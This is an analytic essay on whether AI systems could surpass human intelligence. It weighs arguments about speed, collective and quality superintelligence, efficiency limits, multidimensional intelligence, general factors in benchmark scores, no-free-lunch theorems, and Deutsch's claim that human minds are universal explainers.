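Shah and colleagues also claim that there is no principled argument for progress to stop at the level of the best people. They call their main evidence "somewhat anecdotal", because it is that they looked for such an argument and didn't find one. A failed search is stronger evidence when the thing would have been easy to find, but a good argument can go unnoticed for a long time. They also give two positive reasons. Several superhuman systems work quite differently from people, so human limits need not apply to them. AI ability has also risen with computing power, which can keep growing.

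Genewein and colleagues describe a candidate for the missing argument, the "abstraction barrier", which one of them, Alexander Lerchner, proposed. Current systems learn mainly from human writing, which already divides the world into human concepts such as force and cause. They may be able to recombine these concepts very well but not form new ones from raw observation. Suppose a modern model were trained on as much text as today's models, but none from Newton's time or later. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that the model would reason its way to general relativity, since it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation. If the barrier is real, a single AI system might exceed people only in speed and memory.

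But no individual born before Newton would have got to general relativity either. People reached it more than two centuries after Newton, with a great deal of observation and experiment. The example suggests that new concepts require observing and testing the world, which is a problem for a system that only reads. A system that can run experiments might avoid this problem, though it would have to wait for the results.

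Machines have also found patterns that nobody had described to them. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself, and Shah and colleagues say AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, has an intuitive understanding of proteins far beyond any person's. These successes show that machines can learn more than people already know, but they don't show that a machine could invent a concept like energy, because games and proteins are narrow fields with clear right answers.

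### Speed, numbers and quality

Machines might outdo people even without ever having an idea that a person could not have. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains. He described three forms it could take in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, a speed superintelligence does what a person does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot.

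A mind that ran a thousand times faster than a person's would get through a year of thinking in under nine hours, even if every thought was one an ordinary person could have had. To such a mind, a cup falling off a table would appear to take six or seven minutes to reach the floor, and a day-long experiment would feel like almost three years of waiting.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, argues in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that speed is not enough, because a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy replies in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) that nobody has tried the experiment, and that a dog might play a decent game after thousands of years of training. The case for speed holds even if Walsh is right about dogs, because speed multiplies whatever abilities a mind already has. A mathematician who thought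 fast enough could do twenty years' work in a week.

The mathematician might still spend the whole week stuck, because some problems need a new idea more than time. Genewein and colleagues report a similar limit in today's AI models, which improve with more computing power to work on an answer but level off fairly soon.

A collective is useful only if it can divide up the work. Suppose a project would take one person 100 days, including 90 days of tasks that different people could do at the same time. A thousand copies of that person would still need just over ten days, because the remaining tasks have to be done one after another. One copy running a thousand times faster would finish the whole project in a tenth of a day.

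Human organisations already achieve things that no individual could, and digital minds would have further advantages. Engineers can copy a trained system along with everything it has learned, and the copies can share their experience directly. Genewein and colleagues think that millions of human-level systems, each running much faster than a person, would almost certainly amount to superintelligence. By their definition, a superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem.

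However, copies may add less than the same number of people would. Much of a human group's strength comes from differences among its members, while identical systems are likely to share blind spots. Genewein and colleagues treat the gain from combining similar systems as an open question.

Machines could think faster than people, or work in greater numbers, without having any thought that a person could not have. Someone who believes that no mind could understand anything beyond human understanding can therefore still expect machines to achieve far more than people do, even if every individual machine stopped at the human level.

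Higher-quality intelligence would require something new, and the evidence for it is mostly analogy. Bostrom compares people with other animals, and people who have a particular mental ability with those who lack it. Most people recognise a friend's face at a glance. Someone without that ability can study the nose and the hairline one at a time and still be unsure who it is. People may be in that position when they read a long computer program line by line, and a machine might have a faculty that works as well for programs as human vision does for faces. Nobody knows how many such faculties are possible or how much they would help.

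Bostrom thinks the differences between the three forms would matter less in the long run, because any one of them could eventually develop the technology to build the others. In a Gresham College lecture, Wilks (2019) called this conclusion odd, at least for mere speed. A fast mind would succeed only if it could work out how to design a better mind at all.

### What variation shows

If natural ability varies enormously, the best human looks like just one point on a long line. According to *Plenty of Room Above Us*, a chapter of an online book, the difference between Einstein and a village idiot is tiny compared with the difference between the village idiot and a mouse. On this view, accidents set the level of human ability, such as how slowly neurons fire and how large a skull can pass through the birth canal. Walsh agrees that human intelligence is nothing special and places it on a spectrum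 that runs from the cockroach through the mouse, but he uses the point to argue against the idea that AI will suddenly take off once it reaches the human level.

The variation among people does not show that ability can exceed the best human's. Skill at noughts and crosses ranges from toddlers who don't know the rules to adults who never lose, and nobody will ever play better than those adults. The spread of ability near the top is more informative. When an exam is too easy, many candidates bunch at or just below full marks, and the best people should bunch in the same way if they are close to a limit. IQ scores cannot show whether this happens, because test designers scale the scores to fit a bell curve.

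Where there is no bunching, the human record depends partly on how many people there are. If some ability follows a bell curve with no upper limit, the best of eight billion people would be about 6.3 standard deviations above the average, and the best of eighty billion about 6.7. (A standard deviation measures how far people typically are from the average.) In this example the record reflects the size of the population, not a limit on the ability, as in the argument from variation. But the example assumes that there is no limit, so it cannot be evidence that there isn't one.

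Comparisons between species also mix up the ability of single brains with the achievements of groups. Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. He also thinks that a person without help or education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Much of the human advantage may therefore come from culture, which lets each generation build on the last. If culture was a threshold, crossing it does not guarantee that there is another one higher up, even if our species is near the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation, as some people infer from human history.

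Variation among people does support the more modest conclusion that a machine could surpass every individual without exceeding the best human performance at any task. The best mathematician, surgeon and diplomat are three different people whose brains share the same general design, and a machine that equalled all three would have a wider range of skills at that level than any one person. Genewein and colleagues say that a system that only reached expert level, but did so across a broad range of tasks, would arguably already be a form of superintelligence.

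### Whether the limits could be close

*Plenty of Room Above Us* ends by claiming that nothing in principle stops machines from surpassing people at designing technology by as much as they do at arithmetic. The claim rests on the absence of a known barrier. People are unusually bad at arithmetic, so the size of machines' lead there is a poor guide to how far they could surpass people at other tasks.

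Walsh objects to this step. He expects machines to surpass people, and in 2016 he thought it would take 30 or 40 years, but he doubts that runaway growth in their intelligence will follow. One reason is that their intelligence may meet limits, some of them physical, such as the speed of light, and others that may emerge from complexity itself. His example is Dunbar's number, a limit of between 100 and 250 on the stable relationships in a human social group. It comes from an observed link between brain size and group size in primates, and nobody would have guessed it from the laws of physics. Walsh sees no reason to think people are near a limit on intelligence, but he also sees "little reason why any such limits are necessarily far beyond our own intelligence".

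Walsh adds that some problems become harder faster than machines can improve. Suppose a driver has time to compare all 120 orders for making five deliveries. In the same time, a machine a billion times faster could compare every order for 14 deliveries, but not for 15. In practice, much longer rounds can be planned with good shortcuts that avoid comparing every route. Walsh accepts that such shortcuts often work, but expects that even a superhuman intelligence could not solve some problems well. People can't solve those problems well either, so they aren't evidence that people are near the limit of what is possible on other problems.

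Progress could also slow down without hitting a barrier. If an AI system's first improvement raises its intelligence by half, and each later one adds half as much as the one before, its intelligence will never more than double. Yampolskiy replies that shrinking gains can still add up without limit, as in the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. This is true, but that sum takes 12,367 terms to pass 10 and about 272 million to pass 20, so a system that improved this way would soon seem to have stopped improving.

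Yampolskiy answers the argument from limits by saying that the limits may be too far away to matter, but this only sets one possibility against another. A better reply is that a limit just above the best human would be a coincidence unless something connected it to people, since many levels of ability are conceivable between a mouse and whatever physics allows. Physics does not seem to provide that connection. Shah and colleagues cite a calculation by Seth Lloyd in which the physical limits on computing would not stop computers from doubling in power every 18 months until about 2250. A limit just above the human champion was also conceivable in chess and Go, but machines improved well beyond that level.

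This reply depends on the assumption that nothing ties the limit to human ability. Evolution might tie it there, if it improved brains until they met some barrier that machines would also meet. Training might too, since recent reinforcement learning has relied heavily on answers that a computer can check. Ord warns that performance may level off where no such check exists, even with unlimited computing power.

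If people do the grading instead, a system gains nothing from work that is better than its graders can recognise. Other AI systems could help the graders, but Genewein and colleagues regard measuring general ability beyond the human level as an unsolved problem. A better training method could raise this limit. Until then, the limit would matter most for work such as diplomacy, where it may take decades to learn whether a treaty was a good one.

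## The case that people are already close to the limit

A limit just above the best human would be less of a coincidence if intelligence were a kind of efficiency, because no efficiency can exceed 100%. François Chollet argued in March 2026 that intelligence is a kind of efficiency, in posts that the economics writer Noah Smith quotes in the newsletter Noahpinion. Chollet objects to people imagining a future AI with an IQ of 10,000, as though intelligence were like height. "Intelligence is a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound," he writes. As in his 2019 paper, he means how efficiently a system turns experience into new skills. He compares improving it to making a ball rounder, which makes hardly any difference once the ball is round enough.

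One measure of an object's roundness is the surface area of a sphere with the same volume divided by the object's own surface area. A cube scores 0.81, a twenty-sided die 0.94, and a ball made of flat panels in the pattern of a football 0.97. The maximum is 1, so the football's score can rise by only about 3%. A sheet of writing paper scores about 0.01, which could rise roughly 75-fold. Chollet's comparison therefore removes the coincidence only if people are close to the limit, like the football, rather than far from it, like the paper.

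Chollet accepts that smart individuals fall a little short of the limit, and that machines will be faster, with more working memory and perfect recall. But he counts these advantages separately from intelligence, and thinks people can get most of them from external tools, such as pencil and paper for long multiplication. According to Morning Coffee's *Will AIs Exceed Human Intelligence?* (2026), he argued more broadly in 2017 that most human intelligence lies in civilisation rather than in individual brains.

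### Efficiency and results

Even if people were at the limit of efficiency, machines that ran faster or in many copies could still get much better results, just as a powerful car with poor fuel economy can win a race.

Suppose an ideal learner needs to hear 100 failures to recognise the sound of a failing lift motor, and a human engineer needs 125. The engineer is close to the limit, but at five failures a year will take 25 years to learn the sound. A machine that needs 1,000 failures is only a tenth as efficient as the ideal learner, but if it listens to enough lifts to hear 5,000 failures a year, it will learn the sound in under eleven weeks.

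An experiment on persuasion shows how much speed and volume can matter. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI beat even elite debaters. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed, with a typical wait of 92 seconds, its lead of 4.1 percentage points over coached debaters collapsed. This fits Chollet's view that machines gain mostly from removing biological bottlenecks. But the AI still won when it could write freely, and an aid such as a notebook would not have increased the debaters' typing speed.

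### Whether tools make up the difference

Tools may be no better at making up for people's limited working memory than for their limited speed. The blogger Alex Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, calls the appeal to tools the weakest point in Chollet's argument. A person can write down 500 variables in a notebook but still think about only seven or so at a time, so they may miss a pattern that involves many more.

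A lamp with eight switches might be on whenever an odd number of them are up. If someone sets the switches at random, a person who watches only seven of them will find no connection with the lamp, because the eighth is as likely to be up as down. A person who suspects the rule can easily check it by counting the switches that are up. In this case, a pencil helps a lot with testing the right idea but much less with coming up with it.

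Towell's example is protein folding, in which all the parts of a long molecule affect one another at once. Scientists worked on it for decades with supercomputers before DeepMind's AlphaFold succeeded. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay critical of the idea that people are near the limit, puts the accuracy of earlier methods at about 40% and AlphaFold's at about 90%.

But AlphaFold is also a tool that biologists use every day. If its predictions count as human ability, machines can never get ahead of people, because every better machine makes its users better too. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that counting tools this way makes the claim true by definition. A fair comparison has to specify in advance which tools people may use.

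From 1998, the chess champion Garry Kasparov argued that a person using a computer as a tool could beat the strongest computer playing alone. By around 2013, according to the same essay, the person no longer improved the computer's play.

### Measuring the distance

Even if there is a maximum, people may not be near it. Showing that they are would require measuring the distance, which nobody has done for human learning. Engineers can do this for engines because they can measure both the fuel and the work. They know that Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 turned less than 1% of the energy in its coal into useful work, and that the best gas power stations now convert more than 60%.

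It isn't clear what standard to use for judging how well people learn from a few examples, which is where they seem most impressive. Towell takes the ideal to be Solomonoff's predictor, but its forecasts from only a few observations depend on the choice of programming language, so there is no single perfect score.

Towell draws a similar conclusion from the no-free-lunch theorems, since a learner suited to one class of problems will do badly on another. People may be close to the best possible learners for the problems their ancestors faced, such as keeping track of a few companions or planning a short series of steps with a tool. That would not make them good at problems with hundreds of interacting parts.

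Towell accepts some of the evidence for Chollet's view. People solve about 85% of Chollet's ARC puzzles, and for years they did far better than machines, but the leading models have since caught up. Solving 85% of the puzzles also doesn't mean that people are 85% efficient.

Scott Alexander, a writer who works on AI forecasts, raises another difficulty in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He says people differ by orders of magnitude in how much data they need to learn something. If one person needs a hundred examples where another needs one, the slower learner cannot be at more than 1% of the limit, wherever the limit is, so only the quickest learners could be close to it. But Alexander supports the claim with a proverb, not a measurement, and the quick learner may have known more to begin with, which Chollet's measure would account for.

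Machines, meanwhile, are getting better at learning from limited data. The Gwern.net newsletter *March 2026 News* (2026) links to a contest in which entrants train language models on a fixed amount of text, using as much computing as they like. The entrants had made their models 5.5 times as data-efficient, partly by going over the same text repeatedly and combining several models, so the earlier methods were clearly far from the limit. It will remain unclear whether people are also far from the limit unless a machine overtakes them.

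### Tasks that are not like chess

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also think people are near a limit at much of what they do, but they argue from the nature of the tasks. In an essay published in April 2025, they wrote that there are relatively few real tasks in which human limitations matter as much as they do in chess. In many others, they think, a lot of error is unavoidable, and people already make little more than that.

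In the talk *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes three kinds of limits: computational, as in chess; intrinsic, as in writing; and knowledge, as in medical research. More computing helps most with chess, where a program can examine far more positions than a person can. A medical researcher who thought a thousand times faster would still have to wait for a trial to find out whether a drug works.

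More tasks may resemble chess than this suggests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* gives protein structure and theorem proving as examples where people were nowhere near an irreducible limit and speed was not the main obstacle. The investor Clifford Sosin, whom Noahpinion quotes, adds coding and most administrative work, because these fields are fairly regular, so reasoning can fill the gaps between known facts, and someone can check the answers. Sosin agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, however, that most important problems are different. Complex systems behave in ways that reasoning alone can't work out, so a better thinker still needs new facts.

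Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections. They expected this to hold particularly for teams of people, and especially for teams with simple automated tools. They made the same prediction for persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

The condition about self-interest excludes many experiments. In one study that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, some participants only had to say at the end whether they believed a claim, which required no sacrifice. Others could give a £20 bonus to charity, but people often give to charity anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such tests don't necessarily show whether AI could persuade someone to do something dangerous.

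### How much room there is in forecasting

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the irreducible error in forecasting isn't fixed. Better polls would lower it, and research done with AI might help train better forecasters. But they argue that forecasting, unlike chess, doesn't benefit from huge amounts of computation, so a trained team with simple tools can get almost everything out of the available data.

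Suppose the polls justify giving the favourite in every election a 70% chance. A forecaster who always says 70% will have an average squared error of 0.21, and nobody with the same polls can do better. A team that always says 60% will average 0.22, which is already near the limit. It would take about 340 independent elections to be reasonably sure that the difference was not luck.

If better polls showed which three-quarters of the favourites had a 90% chance of winning and which quarter had 10%, the lowest possible error would fall to 0.09. The new information would reduce the error twelve times as much as perfect use of the old information.

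Alexander accepts that some error can't be eliminated but sees no reason for the limit to be at the human level. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who began studying political forecasts in about 1985, identified a small group of "superforecasters" who outperformed the previous best. Around 2015 the forecasting site Metaculus developed better ways of combining many people's forecasts. Alexander suspects that anyone looking for the limit in 1980 would have put it at the level of professional pundits, and someone in 2010 at the level of a single superforecaster.

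Narayanan and Kapoor reply that Alexander is arguing about human biology, while they are talking about what trained people can do with their tools, an ability they expect to keep improving. This answers his point that evolution had no reason to produce perfect forecasters. It doesn't answer his point that if each earlier best fell short of the limit, the present best may too. But the record can't show how much room remains, because scores can keep improving right up to a limit. Alexander himself thinks there may not be much room left, and calls forecasting a well-chosen example.

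Other critics compare Narayanan and Kapoor to the chess players who doubted computers. In 1968 David Levy, an international master, bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won the bet. In 1996 he said he would stake his life on Kasparov beating IBM's Deep Blue 6–0. Kasparov won 4–2 and lost the rematch the following year. But Levy underestimated a machine, which is a different mistake from overestimating how close people are to perfect play, and Narayanan and Kapoor already agree that machines far surpass people at chess.

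### Everyday judgement

About a year before Chollet's posts, Noah Smith suggested that people are highly specialised. They may be near the theoretical maximum at finding patterns in sparse data, combining those patterns into intuition and judgement, and putting them into words, but far from it at other things.

Smith writes that talking to the mathematician Terence Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao would sound like a fairly smart ordinary person if asked where to get lunch. Smith expects AI to become better than Tao at mathematics. He thinks it may never be much better than the most thoughtful people at choosing lunch or recommending films, because doing so may be mathematically impossible, though he says nobody knows yet. He thinks AI could greatly raise output even if he is right.

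This would explain why AI had improved so much at mathematics and coding while ordinary conversation with a chatbot did not seem much more intelligent. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* describes a similar difference in older tasks, where computers are further ahead of people at multiplication than at chess, probably because chess involves strategic patterns that brains handle reasonably well. If the lead is smaller on tasks that depend more on such patterns, it might almost disappear for everyday judgement. But machines might also have little or no lead on a task because developers have not yet found a good way to train them for it.

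Tao is a weak example in one respect, because he has spent decades studying mathematics but has probably not studied how to recommend lunch. It is also unclear what limits lunch recommendations. If the diner's tastes change unpredictably from day to day, nobody can do much better. But a friend may know only a dozen restaurants and a few of the diner's favourite meals, while an AI system might have a record of everything the diner had eaten for ten years, along with the opinions of a million other people. With so much more data, it could give much better advice even if Smith is right about what people do with the little they know.

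### Observations that would decide the matter

Researchers could test Chollet's claim by giving people and machines unfamiliar tasks and counting how many examples each needs, after adjusting as well as possible for what they already know. If a machine needed only a tenth as many examples as the quickest people, those people could be at no more than 10% of the limit. If machines of very different designs all stopped improving at roughly the human level, whatever their developers tried, that would support Chollet's claim. The machines would have to learn from different material, because training on the same human writing might stop them all at the same point.

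The tasks should include patterns that involve many variables at once. If people learned familiar kinds of patterns about as efficiently as the best machines but did far worse on the many-variable ones, Towell's account would fit the results better than Chollet's.

Testing the election prediction requires several hundred questions about future events and a trained human team with simple tools. A consistent and substantial lead for AI would refute the prediction. A tie would be harder to interpret, because both sides might be missing the same pattern. Narayanan and Kapoor set no deadline and did not say how large a lead would be meaningful, so the testers would have to agree on that beforehand. Choosing the human team is also difficult. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) points out that a similar kind of forecasting, unlike chess, has no settled best human.

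The result might depend on what counts as available information. Before an election, an AI system could read every local newspaper in the country, but a team of ten people could not. If the system won for that reason, Narayanan and Kapoor could say it had better data. Their critics could answer that the newspapers were available to everyone and people were too slow to read them all, which would make forecasting more like chess. Running the contest twice, once with a fixed set of documents and once with no restriction, would separate the two explanations.

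Persuasion is harder to test because researchers cannot ethically talk people into serious harm. They could instead give participants a substantial sum of money, compare how well AI and trained people persuade them to spend it on something worthless, and reimburse them afterwards. If AI did much better, that would count against the prediction where money is at stake, but it would not show whether people could be persuaded to risk their safety.

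Smith's lunch example would make a cheaper experiment. Friends and an AI system could use the same few facts to predict how diners will rate a meal out of ten. Some diners could eat the same meal on several days to show how much their ratings vary. If those ratings typically differ from the diner's average by one point, nobody who knows only the diner's usual tastes could expect to predict them more closely than that. Friends who were typically wrong by 1.1 points would be near the limit. If they were wrong by three points and the AI system by only 1.5, Smith would be wrong that people are close to the limit in this case.

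## The case that there is no single scale, or that human minds are already universal

Asking how close people are to a limit assumes that minds can be ranked on a single scale. Some critics reply that intelligence has too many dimensions for that. The physicist David Deutsch objects for a different reason. He thinks people can already understand anything that any mind could, so other minds could surpass them only in speed and memory.

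### Many dimensions

Kelly (2017), the founding executive editor of Wired, points out in *The AI Cargo Cult* that nobody has found a way to rank animals as different as an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is unintelligent in other ways. Kelly concludes that intelligence is a mixture of many abilities, each with its own scale, and that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. Calculators surpassed people at arithmetic long ago, and he expects future machines to surpass people in many more abilities, but he thinks that "no one entity will do all we do better".

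Mike Brock's essay *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, from Notes from the Circus, makes the narrower argument that even a correct ranking of minds would not show how much intelligence each one has. Geologists rank minerals on the Mohs scale by which scratches which. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard. IQ also ranks people relative to one another. It has no zero, so someone who scores 140 does not have twice the intelligence of someone who scores 70.

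Brock uses this against forecasts that extend a straight line through past AI models. Leopold Aschenbrenner, for instance, compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a "smart high schooler", and expected the line to continue. If the steps on the scale have no fixed size, the line has no definite slope. But a ranking is still enough to show that a machine has passed people, just as diamond scratches topaz whatever numbers geologists give them.

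The philosopher Tim Crane, whom Arnold (2026) interviewed in *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, doubts that intelligence is something we can rank. He thinks "intelligent", like "moral", is a word of praise, and that we use it for how well someone carries out a mental task. On this view, intelligence has no hidden nature for scientists to discover, and there is no scale running from bacteria to philosophers. This counts against looking for one ingredient behind every skill, but we can still compare how well a person and a machine play chess.

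### Test scores that rise together

The best evidence for a single scale is that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed this in 1904 and summed it up in one number, g, for general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that g typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in people's scores.

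For example, if every pair of tests in a set of ten had a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the best single summary of the ten scores would capture 55% of the variation. If the tests were unrelated, it would capture only 10%. The choice of tests makes little difference to g, since separately designed sets of tests have produced versions of it that correlate at more than 0.95.

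AI models show the same pattern, often more strongly. Ilić and Gignac found that one factor explained 66% of the variation among 591 language models on 12 tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten tests. The pattern seems to hold for creativity too. *AGC-Bench* (2026) covers 83 models in six creative fields, including storytelling, and one factor explains 81.5% of the variation. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an exception, an earlier study of 29 models that needed three factors.

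Part of the pattern comes from progress over time. New models are better than old ones at nearly everything, so their scores rise together whatever the tests have in common. In Krakauer's own data on 19 models and five tests, one factor explained 90% of the variation, and it still explained 77% after he allowed for release dates.

The factor may also be weakening. On four of the tests, it explained 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four models released after September 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length. The later group is too small to confirm a decline.

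Krakauer looks for specialisation by subtracting the common factor from models' test scores and examining what remains. The remainders mostly correlate negatively, with an average of −0.24, but this is little evidence that models trade strength in one area for weakness in another. When five tests count about equally towards the common factor, each model's remainders must nearly cancel out, so their average correlation would be about −0.25 even if they were pure noise. The positive correlations between difficult mathematics and difficult science (+0.59) and between simple arithmetic and programming (+0.53) are more informative.

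A common factor need not have a common cause. In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues showed that the same correlations appear if separate abilities help one another to develop. A child who learns to read well, for example, will find it easier to learn history.

The factor also describes only the group it came from. People with long arms tend to have long legs, so one number for size sums up both fairly well. That number would be a poor guide to gibbons, whose arms are longer than their legs. In the same way, g ranks people and the factor in AI scores ranks AI models, but neither shows that people and machines belong on one scale. Kelly's picture of separate dimensions is too simple within each group, but it may still be right when comparing the two.

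### No free lunch

Kelly also argues that no mind can be good at everything because every design involves trade-offs. Others support this idea with the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready developed in the 1990s. The original search theorem covers methods that look for the best of many options and learn about an option only by trying it. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) explains that any two such methods that never try the same option twice do equally well, by any measure of success, when averaged over every possible way of assigning values to the options.

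A similar theorem applies to learning. Suppose a forecaster sees four days of weather, each wet or dry, and has to predict the fifth. There are 32 possible sequences of five days. Always predicting that the fifth day will be like the fourth is right in 16 of them, and so is always predicting the opposite. If all 32 are equally likely, the fifth day is as likely to be wet as dry even after four dry days, so past weather doesn't help the forecaster predict it.

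Real weather does not work like that, because dry days tend to follow dry days. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, describe exactly when the search theorem applies to a set of equally likely problems. For each problem, the set must also contain every version that shuffles the same values among the options. If one problem is to find the highest point on a map of Scotland, the others must include every map that rearranges the same heights, even those where a peak stands next to a point at sea level. Walking uphill is no better than wandering on most of those maps, but it works quite well on the real one because neighbouring places have similar heights.

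*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) uses compression to show how unusual the real world is. At most about one in 500,000 strings of 1,000 binary digits can be shortened by 20 digits or more, but real data often shrink far more than that. Data from different subjects also share some kinds of regularity. Networks designed to recognise images could still learn from tables of information, on subjects such as airline delays, that had been rearranged into the shape of pictures.

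However, Wolpert (2020) warns in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that showing that the world is regular does not show which method suits it. A method does well when it matches the problems it is used on. He imagines two scientists with the same list of methods. One picks the method that has predicted new data best, and the other picks the one that has predicted it worst. Averaged over all possible worlds, the second scientist does just as well, so preferring the first assumes something about the world we live in.

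We can therefore learn little from the theorems about how far machines could surpass people. Averaged over all possible problems, nothing, including a person, does better than random guessing. But a machine could beat people on every problem that actually arises without contradicting the theorems.

### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 two well-known figures in AI argued in public about whether general intelligence exists. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that it does not, as reported in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He thinks people are highly specialised and their generality is an illusion. His example was chess, which people play badly because they cannot remember enough lines of play.

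Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. He calls a system general if it could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and he thinks human brains and the largest AI models come close to this. He was also more impressed than LeCun by human chess, because people evolved to hunt and gather and yet invented the game, along with science and the Boeing 747.

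LeCun and three colleagues replied in February 2026 with *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that even if the brain could learn anything with unlimited time and memory, real people have little of either and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. People don't notice this limit because they cannot see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, is good at chess only compared with other people.

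Hassabis and LeCun agree on more than their language suggests. Hassabis is describing what a mind could learn if it had no limits, while LeCun is describing what a mind can do within its limits. Neither position puts people near the top of the range of possible ability, and LeCun's chess example suggests that they may be far below it in any field that evolution did not prepare them for.

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to replace the goal of general intelligence with that of building systems that can learn to beat people at any human task and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new skills. But a system might learn languages quickly and learn to walk slowly. Combining these speeds into a single scale requires deciding how much each skill matters, and the paper leaves the definition of usefulness open.

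### Ahead on every dimension

A machine could be better than people at everything even if no single scale of intelligence exists. Suppose Ana, Ben and a machine have these marks out of ten:

| | Mathematics | Diplomacy | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Ben | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Machine | 10 | 9 | 7 |

Ben's marks add up to 19 and Ana's to 18. If mathematics counts double, Ana leads by 27 to 24. The table doesn't show which of them is more intelligent. But the machine is ahead of both however much weight each subject gets. It would still be ahead if the marks, like Mohs numbers, showed only who was better in each subject.

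LeCun seems to hold both views. He denies that general intelligence exists, but a discussion titled *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes him as saying that machines will "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent".

Kelly thinks trade-offs will prevent this. He notes that after two centuries of industry, no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task, although for almost any one task, some machine can. Goldfeder and colleagues similarly argue that a computing system that has to fold both proteins and laundry will probably fold proteins less well than one that only folds proteins.

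Both arguments compare a generalist with a specialist, but surpassing people is an easier test. Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing power and there are 50 tasks, each of which needs one unit to beat the best human. A specialist could put all 100 units into a single task. A generalist with two units for each task would lose to a specialist at any one of them, but would still beat people at all 50. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that the generalist's share for each task would shrink to nothing if the number of tasks were infinite, but people perform only a finite number.

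A developer can also put many specialist programs inside one system and send each task to the right one. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that this could work and regard it as another way to specialise. A crane, a lathe and a racing car are hard to combine in one body, but programs can share a computer. Kelly's comparison with physical machines is therefore weaker for mental tasks than for tasks that need a body.

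If intelligence has separate dimensions, loose comparisons are harder to defend, such as the claim that a superintelligence would treat us as we treat gorillas. Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, replies that anyone who makes this claim should specify what the machine could do and how that would give it power over people who resist; being better at cooking, for example, would not be enough.

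### Whether people can understand anything

Hassabis's reply to LeCun resembles a longer argument by Deutsch, who helped found the theory of quantum computing. In *David Deutsch*, an interview for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he begins with the brain's hardware, arguing that it can run any computer program, limited only by speed and memory. People can extend both with machines, though he concedes that some problems would still take longer than the age of the universe to solve.

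The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes Deutsch's response from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. Deutsch argues that if the obstacle is speed or memory, computers can remove it, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If it is anything else, he argues, Rees is saying that part of the world has no explanation, which Deutsch considers no better than believing in the supernatural.

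Deutsch gives a similar answer to the idea that an insight might need a special piece of brain. That piece would work by sending signals to the rest of the brain, so an artificial device that computed the same signals could replace it. In his view, an AI that could really explain things would have the same range as a human being. He therefore calls such machines "people" too (Deutsch, 2019).

The argument about hardware rests on Turing's 1936 proof that one machine can carry out the steps of any other. The argument about ideas depends on the claim that a mind able to explain some things can explain everything that has an explanation, which nobody has proved. Deutsch's choice between slow computers and the supernatural also leaves out the possibility that some explanations are too long or too tangled for a human being to take in.

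Deutsch would probably treat length as a memory problem and solve it by adding hardware, but his claim would then be about people with extra hardware. One reply to the passage from his book compares this enhancement to growing up. A five-year-old can learn to follow the rules of logic one at a time without knowing what they are for. As an adult, the same person understands their purpose but cannot go back and explain it to the child. Similarly, an enhanced person might understand anything and still be unable to explain it to the rest of us.

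Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, asked whether Deutsch's theory fits the differences among people. More than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level on a national literacy survey, and some of them can't find the expiry date on a driving licence. Patel asked whether they could have invented the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, apart from those with brain damage, if they acquired the right ideas and cared enough to learn. He compared them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never care enough to learn it.

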